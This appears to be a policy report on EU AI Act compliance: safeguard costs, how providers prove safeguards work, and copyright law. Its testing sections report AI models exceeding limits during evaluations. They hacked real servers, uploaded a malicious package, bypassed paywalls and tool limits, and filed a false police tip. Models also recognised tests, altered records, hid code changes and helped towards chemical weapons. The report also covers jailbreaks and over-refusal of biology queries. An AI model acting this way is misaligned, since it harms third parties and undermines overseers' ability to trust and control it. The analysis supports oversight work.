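The average hides how unevenly safeguards affect users. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully test the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A biologist could hardly use the model for work, though a novelist might never have noticed the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An August update cut these interventions by about 85%, but queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

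Outside pressure can also raise the error rate. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws, so the technique gave attackers nothing new. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. If Anthropic's account is right, the classifier inconvenienced programmers while preventing very little harm. Anthropic later reported 60% fewer false positives from its cyber safeguards in the next version, Fable 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*.

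### Skilled staff

Staff costs are the hardest to estimate. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams, but it didn't say how many people worked on them. It also set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of new ways to defeat the safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the 2026 classifier system. Staff spent several weeks making the biology screen more precise by rewriting its rules, consulting experts and retraining it.

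The compute cost of screening grows with traffic, so a provider with few customers pays little for it. Staff costs don't shrink in the same way. If a provider needs 20 specialists at €200,000 each per year, it spends €4 million a year, which is 0.04% of turnover for a company that takes in €10 billion and 40% for one that takes in €10 million.

### Who bears the burden

A large laboratory can spread these fixed costs over many customers and several models. It can also pass flagged requests to a weaker model of its own, as Anthropic did. A small provider with a single model may only be able to refuse them.

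Even screening can cost a small provider proportionally more. The 1% overhead is for a large model, Claude Opus 4, and nearly all of it comes from the separate classifier. The same classifier would add about 10% to the cost of running a model that is a tenth as expensive. A small provider could use a smaller classifier, but it would then have to measure how much protection it had lost. However, most small providers do not face the AI Act's heaviest duties, because few of them train models above 10^25 FLOP.

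Open-weight providers don't pay to screen requests on other people's computers, but they can't make anyone else screen them. Further training usually removes a model's refusals within a few hundred steps, according to *Deep Ignorance*. The models trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training, but that attack used only about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training. No defence the researchers tried withstood further training combined with dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

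An open-weight provider therefore has to do its safety work before release, and can't correct mistakes in copies people have already downloaded. By contrast, Anthropic could tighten one screen and loosen another within weeks of launching Fable 5. If the Commission ordered a model recall, an open-weight provider could take down its own download page, but existing copies would stay in use.

The law gives some relief to open-weight providers whose models don't pose systemic risk. They are exempt from the documentation duties, and according to the European Commission, those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there either. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution, and may not charge for it.

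A company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on none of the provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, that threshold is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take more than 3 trillion further tokens. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other, as the law firm Freshfields explains. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data.

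This spares many companies from paperwork about models they didn't build. But compute is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety. The 300-million-token attack in *Deep Ignorance* would have needed about 600 times as many tokens to reach the one-third threshold, so a company could remove a model's refusals and stay far below it. Freshfields describes the underlying test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment. That leaves some room to treat a small but dangerous modification differently, though the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

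### Should duties depend on size or on potential harm?

The European AI Office's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024) asked how technical safeguards should reflect differences in providers' size and capacity. CIPL wanted support for small firms, while the Actuarial Association of Europe wanted duties to follow potential harm. The association judges that harm by its probability and the damage done, and perhaps by how many people a model reaches. A small firm that couldn't afford the safeguards could limit what customers may use its model for, and expand only as its risk management improved. Homo Digitalis, a civil society group, asked for published risk assessments. Writing these would cost a start-up nearly as much as it would cost Google.

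The actuaries are right about the safeguards themselves, since a model that helps someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when it comes from a company with ten employees. But fixed costs favour large companies, so their position could increase dependence on a single provider, which they list in the same reply as a source of systemic risk. Their suggestion of limiting uses also works only for a provider that runs its own model, because an open-weight provider can forbid a use in its licence but can't prevent it.

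The Code of Practice bases its obligations mostly on potential harm. Its safety and security chapter applies to every signatory whose model poses systemic risk, however small the company. Size matters mainly in reporting, where the AI Act requires the Code's commitments to reflect differences in size and capacity. This division is sensible because a shorter report from a small firm does less damage than a weaker safeguard. For now, matching obligations to harm rarely conflicts with matching them to size, because training above 10^25 FLOP is expensive. Conflicts will become more common if small firms can develop dangerous models through cheaper training methods or by building on open models.

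### What "technically feasible" leaves out

In August 2024, before the Code existed, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures for reducing systemic risk. For each measure, at least 91% of the experts considered it technically feasible. The measures most often called infeasible were identity checks on customers (9%) and unlearning (8%), compared with 2% for filtering inputs and outputs.

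The result shows that experts at the time saw few scientific obstacles, but it is weaker than it sounds. Respondents could mark a measure "not feasible" if they thought the science wasn't mature enough, and the researchers counted everyone else, including those who answered "I don't know", as thinking it feasible. The researchers also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it. Only 7.9% of respondents, about six people, worked in industry, although industry made up 17.2% of those invited. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed practical obstacles as a result, and that they didn't fully consider costs.

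The experts' optimism about screening has held up fairly well, and screening now takes much less compute than it did when they answered. But their answers couldn't show whether a firm with 20 employees could run several of these measures at once, or how many harmless requests a screen would block. Anthropic had a working biology classifier when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, but it took the company until August to produce one that let most people ask about their own lab results.

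## How can a provider show that its safeguards work?

A provider whose model poses systemic risk has to convince the AI Office that its safeguards are good enough. Most of the evidence comes from tests, and a good test result supports a safety claim only if several assumptions hold. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and providers documented failures of nearly all these assumptions.

### What the Code asks for

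*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure. The provider puts its criteria for judging risk in a standing document called a safety and security framework. For each systemic risk, the framework defines tiers of danger, based mainly on what a model can do. A tier for hacking might begin where a model can break into a well-protected company network without human help.

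Before release, the provider tests which tiers the model has reached. It sends the results to the AI Office in a model report, with its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a model that has already been through the process or the provider can't find qualified evaluators. The provider must also report serious incidents, by deadlines that depend on how severe the harm is.

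METR (2025), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published a template framework based mainly on these rules. The template includes a section on when the provider expects its models to reach higher tiers, so the provider has to supply more than evidence that its current model is harmless.

### From a test score to a claim about risk

Suppose a provider wants to show that its safeguards miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, the target in the earlier worked example. If the true miss rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n attempts is

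(1 − p)^n

If a safeguard misses a fraction p of attacks, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent attempts falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A provider therefore needs about 30,000 attempts without a miss to rule out, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 or more. That is feasible for classifiers, since testers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's 2026 system. It is much harder for agents, because a single run can take hours.

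Even 30,000 clean attempts only show that the safeguards stop attempts like those. To conclude that the risk in use is acceptable, the provider also has to assume that:

- the tests cover the abilities and attacks that matter
- the score reflects what the model can do, not just the maximum the test allows
- the model behaves the same way outside tests
- the released model is close enough to the version that the provider tested
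- the harm that still gets through is below an acceptable level

### What public benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well widely used benchmarks match the 13 capabilities and nine propensities (behavioural tendencies) that the Code lists. They reviewed the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and picked five benchmarks that these companies use. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions in total.

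Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tests. The researchers then tried three language models on the same sample and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels agreed best with the experts'. Its agreement with them, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect. Gemini then labelled the whole collection.

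On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question can have several labels, which the researchers also grouped under the Code's four main risks. In the whole collection, 31 questions tested offensive hacking, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five tested autonomy. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

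| Systemic risk | Matching questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Offensive hacking | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

These figures overstate the coverage. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 count because they relate to misalignment with human intent, and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. The high figure for manipulation comes largely from ordinary factual questions, which count because a model can get them wrong by making up an answer.

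But the choice of benchmarks explains part of the gap. According to Prandi and colleagues' own survey, OpenAI and Anthropic use a specialised biosecurity test, SecureBio, which isn't among the six. The study also leaves out confidential evaluations by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. And the number of questions is a poor measure of a test's quality, since one realistic break-in exercise can reveal more about hacking than a thousand multiple-choice questions. So the study is good evidence that a provider can't satisfy the Code by citing the usual public scores, but it doesn't show how thoroughly providers test for these dangers in private.

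### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

On AISI's simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. That result is consistent with any true success rate above about 78%. It sets no upper limit on the model's ability, because a model that could defeat a far better defended network would get the same score. Such a test, which evaluators call saturated, can show that a model has reached a risk tier, but not that it is still below the next one.

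The provider then has to build a harder test or assume that the model needs stricter protections. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons misuse, although it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

Another problem with behavioural tests is that a model may behave well only because it notices it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Haiku 4.5 through scenarios meant to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. In all three kinds of scenario, the model showed in writing that it recognised the test. According to a passage of Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* that the software developer Willison quotes, the company expected that the model was also aware of the test when it didn't write this down. Anthropic withheld the full results because it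 didn't trust them to reflect real behaviour. That was honest, but it left outsiders without a number for the behaviour they might worry about most.

Models can also mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic reports that when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions. So a model's belief that it is in a test can't fully explain why it misbehaves there. Good behaviour in a test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

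Good scores on a familiar test can also make a provider overconfident. After Anthropic greatly reduced misbehaviour in its original blackmail tests, researchers writing on its *Alignment Science Blog* looked for other failures and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

### New models, old evidence

Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about six months. With each new version, it is unclear how much of the old evidence still applies. After Kimi K3.1 Pro, a provider can't assume much even when two models share the same base. The Code allows a provider to test a model less if it is similarly safe to an earlier one, but the provider must first establish that it is.

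More frequent releases also leave less time to build new tests and look closely at the results. A provider can automate much of this work by having one model read another's transcripts, which is how Anthropic searches its records for incidents. The results then depend on how much the reviewing model misses.

### When a test reaches the real world

Giving a model access to the live internet can make a test more realistic. AISI did this deliberately when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the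 time, but no longer is.

Even if all 43 runs had gone well, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7%. A much larger test would have given better evidence, but it would also have created more chances to harm someone.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the live connection in the four incidents with the faulty configuration was an accident caused by a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

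A wider review, which Anthropic began in July, found less serious but more varied behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action. Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In one form, Claude gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

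Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the company cut internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring would stop such behaviour. It had already done so for some of its riskiest cyber evaluations. Anthropic also said that in many of the cases the task was ambiguous or impossible to complete.

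Removing internet access was a sensible precaution, but it makes the tests less informative. A model can't misuse a real website it can't reach, so good behaviour offline can't show whether it would have misused a police form online. Some tasks may also become impossible without the internet, and models tend to misbehave when given impossible tasks. The environment may look more artificial too, which makes it easier for the model to recognise a test.

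Copies of websites can restore some of the realism. Providers can also monitor the model closely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping the task reduces the danger, but it also means nobody sees what the model would have done next.

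### What counts as acceptable?

The target of 1 miss in 10,000 was based on invented figures for the number of requests, the harm per miss and the limit on total harm. A provider can estimate the miss rate by testing and get some idea of the number of requests from its records. The harm per miss is much harder to estimate, and the limit on total harm is a value judgement. If the provider has underestimated the harm per miss tenfold, the target should be 1 in 100,000, and the provider would need about 300,000 test attempts without a miss to support a claim that it meets that target.

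Providers rarely state such a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ran from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the criterion, to 100%, if it met the highest standard. A firm promise scored higher than "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to the four areas they covered. A single researcher scored each area, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

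Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it matched the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
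| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. No company scored above 10% on finding previously unidentified kinds of risk. Several judged their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

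The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, helped to develop. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The grades cover only what companies promise in public, so they don't reflect strong private practices or broken promises. Some documents have also changed since they were graded, including Anthropic's policy, which it replaced in February 2026. The grades are therefore weak evidence of how safe each company is, but they do show that an outsider often can't tell from these frameworks what the company will do when a model becomes dangerous.

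### Judging a provider by its own criteria

The AI Office faces the same difficulty, with legal consequences. If a provider sets the threshold for a tier too high, a dangerous model can satisfy the provider's own framework. The AI Office can object, but it must then defend a different threshold without an agreed standard.

Such a system may also reward vagueness. California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI developers, allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by committing to less. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in hacking tests. This doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but a regulator relying on the final version would have had no such threshold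 to enforce.

Providers usually try to show that their safeguards work by letting outsiders test their models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, third parties with access before release ran some of the evaluations. Outside access can also improve a provider's own checks. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August 2026, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude found no other cases as serious.

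Outside evaluators also bring risks. One partner built all four evaluations in which Claude reached outside systems, and AISI chose to run its Mythos 5 test with internet access.

The AI Office could also use its power to demand access to a model and run its own evaluations. It could keep the tests secret so that developers couldn't train against them, and set its own thresholds instead of relying on criteria that providers wrote for themselves. But evaluating every new model would probably take more specialists than a team of 38 could spare, and models might recognise the AI Office's tests as well.

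A more ambitious approach is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument may be that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The first argument is undermined when models already score near the maximum on the available tests, and the third when a model can recognize that it is being tested. Arguments about controls are likely to be the most reliable, since a provider can retest its safeguards by attacking them whenever it changes the model. A safety case also forces the provider to write down its assumptions, so a regulator can dispute specific ones even when there is no agreed threshold.

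Anthropic (2025) published an early example, which argued that its models from the summer of 2025 posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. It did not cover deliberate misuse by people, and it included an evaluation by Apollo Research. Anthropic published a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. It disclosed that the model had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. The fourth incident involved an early version of the same model and had taken place in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August.

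## What does copyright law leave unsettled for model providers?

Providers often don't know what copyright law requires of them, whereas with weapons or hacking they know what they want to prevent but have trouble showing that they have succeeded. The AI Act obliges them to have a copyright policy, but the underlying rules are older than today's models, and courts have only begun to apply them to AI.

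Copyright gives whoever creates a text, picture or song the exclusive right to copy it and make it available to the public. It protects the way a work expresses something, not the facts or ideas in it. Anyone else needs permission to copy the work, unless the law provides an exception.

Verfassungsblog (2025) distinguishes three points at which a provider may infringe copyright: in training, through the model itself and in the model's output. A provider can be liable at one point but not another. Training usually involves copying works into a dataset, formatting them and processing them. The finished model may still contain some of these works, and its output may repeat one.

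### The EU exception and US fair use

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The company doesn't have to pay, but it needs lawful access to the works and may keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. Rightsholders can opt out of this exception by reserving their rights. Article 3 has a separate exception for scientific research, with no opt-out.

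Suppose a provider collects a million documents. Of these, 100,000 come from websites with valid opt-outs and another 50,000 from a pirate library. The exception covers at most the other 850,000, and the provider needs permission or another exception for the 150,000.

US law has no specific rule for data mining. It has fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case by weighing four factors:

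- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work
- the nature of the work, since novels get more protection than factual texts
- how much of the work the defendant took
- the effect on the market for the work

The defendant has to show that its use was fair. Whether the author objected doesn't determine whether the use was lawful. A provider can program a crawler to respect most opt-outs but not to recognise fair use. The table shows where the main questions stood in early December 2026.

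| Question | Where | Answer so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is copying for training allowed? | EU | Generally yes, according to the Court's adviser | The Court's judgment, which may not address training |
| | US | Yes in two trial court rulings on language models; no for a competing legal search tool | How far the ruling on the search tool reaches |
| What form must an opt-out take? | EU | A robots.txt file is enough; website terms may be | When software can read terms reliably enough |
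| Is the model itself a copy? | Germany | Yes, if it has memorised the work | Whether higher courts agree |
| | UK | No, according to the High Court | Getty's appeal |
| Does EU law reach training abroad? | EU | The AI Act expects copyright policies to cover it | Whether authors can sue under EU copyright law |
| When does an output infringe? | EU | When it recognisably replaces the original, according to the Court's adviser | The judgment, and what precautions are enough |

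### Is copying for training allowed?

Like Company v Google is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals funded by advertising, accuses Google of using its articles to train the models behind the chatbot Gemini and of reproducing them in Gemini's answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the company relies on a right related to copyright, which protects press publishers against certain online uses of their publications, and doesn't claim copyright in the articles themselves.

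Before the judges decide such a case, an advocate general gives them an independent opinion. Maciej Szpunar delivered his on 3 November 2026. He advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles and because training isn't an "online use" of a press publication. For completeness, he still gave his view that the text and data mining exception generally covers training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

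Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, writes that a provider may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical protection, and must respect opt-outs. According to the law firm William Fry, Like Company argued that the exception didn't apply because the training caused economic harm and wasn't scientific research. The research argument is weak, since only Article 3 is limited to scientific research.

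The opinion doesn't bind the Court, though the judges often follow their advocates general. The judges have begun deliberating but have not yet ruled. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If the judges accept that those questions are inadmissible, they may not address training, and providers would have only his non-binding remarks to rely on.

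In the US, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for providers within days of each other in June 2025, for different reasons. In Bartz v Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought, but held that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use, whatever the company did with them later.

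Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement, so the range for 500,000 books is $375 million to $75 billion. A jury could have awarded far more than the settlement. The settlement sets no legal limit, although *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) describes it as a new ceiling for AI copyright exposure. The settlement also did not give Anthropic a licence for future training.

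In Kadrey v Meta, 13 authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had produced almost no evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books, but he stressed that authors with better evidence might well win. Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries. Chhabria judged the downloading together with its purpose, training, so the two judges disagreed about whether a pirated source can make otherwise fair training unlawful. Chhabria left a separate claim about sharing the pirated files for later.

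In Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence, by contrast, the AI developer lost. Ross built a tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, and trained it using material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' database Westlaw. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling against Ross. It was the first US appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

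Both sides in the wider dispute have tried to draw lessons from the Thomson Reuters v. Ross ruling. Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, titled a 2026 article *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that denies protection when there are very few ways to express an idea. But the judges stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Ross used a competitor's material to build a rival product. A general-purpose model has many uses, most of which don't compete with any particular book, so the ruling is a warning mainly for providers whose products replace the works they trained on.

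Providers' best argument is that training uses works to learn things copyright doesn't protect, such as grammar, facts and the way a detective story usually unfolds. People who get the model don't thereby get the novels it was trained on. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, points out that if the model does reproduce a novel, the author can sue over the output. Individual licences would also be very expensive to arrange. If a dataset contained works by five million rightsholders and each negotiation cost €200, the provider would spend €1 billion on negotiations before paying any of them.

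Rightsholders can reply that looking only at outputs misses most of the harm. A model that writes a passable romance novel in minutes can take sales from romance novelists without repeating one of their sentences. The novelists have no claim over the output, because style and plot conventions are free to use. Any payment would have to be for training, where the provider copied their books in full to build a commercial product. Chhabria took this theory of harm, called market dilution, seriously. Alsup rejected it, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

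The rightsholders' economic point is strong but hard to fit into copyright law, which has never protected authors against competition as such. Szpunar says the same, but Schrepel (2026) notes in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar also accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. The providers' point about transaction costs is weaker than it looks, because authors' societies can license many works at once. The Society of Audiovisual Authors asked for this kind of licensing in the 2024 consultation.

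Compulsory licensing might also have drawbacks. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash ruling could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly non-European multinationals sell AI as a service, without solving the problems of consent and fair payment. Under the present EU rule, authors can charge for training on their work only if they first opt out, which is a reasonable compromise if opting out is easy.

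### What form must an opt-out take?

The directive requires rightsholders to reserve their rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner". For online works, it gives machine-readable means as an example, and its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, mention both metadata and a website's terms and conditions. Software can read metadata easily, but terms and conditions are written in prose that is often long and badly organised.

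The usual tool for opting out is the robots.txt file, which can set different rules for different crawlers. Szpunar accepts it, along with Google-Extended, a robots.txt setting that lets a site refuse Gemini training without disappearing from Google's search results. But a file that names particular crawlers may not count as an opt-out against others. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that news publishers who had blocked only certain AI crawlers hadn't validly opted out against HowardsHome, a media monitoring service.

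Courts in Hamburg have considered opt-outs written in ordinary language. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had used one of his pictures to build a dataset for AI training. The law firm REVERA reports that the regional court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research exception, leaving open how Article 4 applies. The court did suggest that plain-language terms might be machine-readable if software could understand them. In December 2025 the appeal court also ruled for LAION. It assessed the opt-out by the technology of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture, and didn't accept that software could have acted on it then.

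Szpunar's test is similar. According to Cornelißen, he thinks terms of use can be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. The same sentence on a website might therefore have had no effect in 2021 and be binding today. A provider needs to know what each page contained and when it copied the page. Its duties also grow as language models get better at interpreting text.

Misreading website terms is probably a bigger obstacle for providers than the cost of reading them. If a provider crawls 10 million sites, each with terms 5,000 tokens long, a small model has to read 50 billion tokens. At an assumed price of €0.10 per million tokens, that costs €5,000. But if the model misreads the terms of 1% of the sites, the provider gets 100,000 sites wrong. The opinion doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

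A common opt-out standard would make this easier, and it has support from different sides. Biga, who considers the opt-out a balanced approach, wants standardised, machine-readable reservations with clear criteria for when they are valid. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have said they will respect a joint robots.txt signal against AI training. The signal doesn't cover chatbots that fetch a page to answer a question, so they can still summarise articles from a publisher that uses it.

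Even a perfect opt-out standard for websites would leave authors with little control over copies elsewhere. A novelist can put an opt-out in her own site's robots.txt file, but that file doesn't apply to an extract that a fan posts on a forum. It also doesn't remove copies a provider made before she added the opt-out.

Refusing can also hurt publishers. Advocate General Szpunar argues that they are in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel points out that, eight paragraphs earlier, Szpunar notes that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a website appears in search results. A publisher that blocks the bots might lose many of its readers, while Google can base its answer on another newspaper. Schrepel's objection is persuasive for chatbot answers but weaker for training,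 because Google-Extended gives publishers a separate way to refuse.

### Is the trained model itself a copy?

If a simple request makes a model recite song lyrics, the model's parameters must contain that information in some form, even though a person looking at those numbers wouldn't find any lyrics. Courts in Munich and London have disagreed about the legal consequences.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The court held that the text and data mining exception didn't apply, because it allows copies needed for analysis and a permanent copy in the model isn't one of them.

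The same court applied this reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the American company Suno. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, which also discards some of the original but is plainly a copy. They ordered Suno to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). Both judgments are first-instance rulings.

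Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK. It argued instead that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model there. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because, on the evidence, the model had never stored Getty's pictures. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, but the appeal won't settle every UK question about AI and copyright, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

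The Munich and London decisions conflict in their reasoning, and The Freelance describes them as directly contradictory, but the evidence also differed. GEMA could show that the models output particular songs, whereas Getty's remaining claim was about the model as a whole. A court could consistently hold that a model is a copy of the few works it can reproduce but not of the millions it can't. That seems the most sensible position, though a model's legal status would then depend on how hard someone had tried to extract works from it.

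If the Munich court is right that a model contains copies of the works it has memorised, a provider can infringe copyright even if it collects its training data lawfully and respects every opt-out. Filtering the output would hide those copies but not remove them. An open-weight provider would be worse off, because every download would create another copy of the memorised works.

### Does EU law reach training done abroad?

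Copyright is territorial, so copying on a server in Virginia normally falls under US law, even if the author lives in Budapest. A provider could therefore train a model in a country with permissive rules and offer it in Europe. Getty's difficulties in London show that training abroad can defeat a claim about the training itself.

To close the gap, a recital in the AI Act states that every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the duty to have a copyright policy, wherever the training takes place. The stated reason is fair competition, since companies that train in Europe would otherwise face stricter rules than those that train elsewhere. But a recital explains a law and can't create a duty by itself. A provider could argue that its policy has to follow EU copyright law only where that law applies, and that it doesn't apply in Virginia. The Commission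 will probably disagree, and it can fine providers for breaching Article 53.

Szpunar's opinion addresses whether EU law can protect authors against training outside the Union, but this is one of the hypothetical questions that the Court may decline to answer. Even a clear answer wouldn't make the location of training a complete defence, for two reasons that the Munich cases illustrate.

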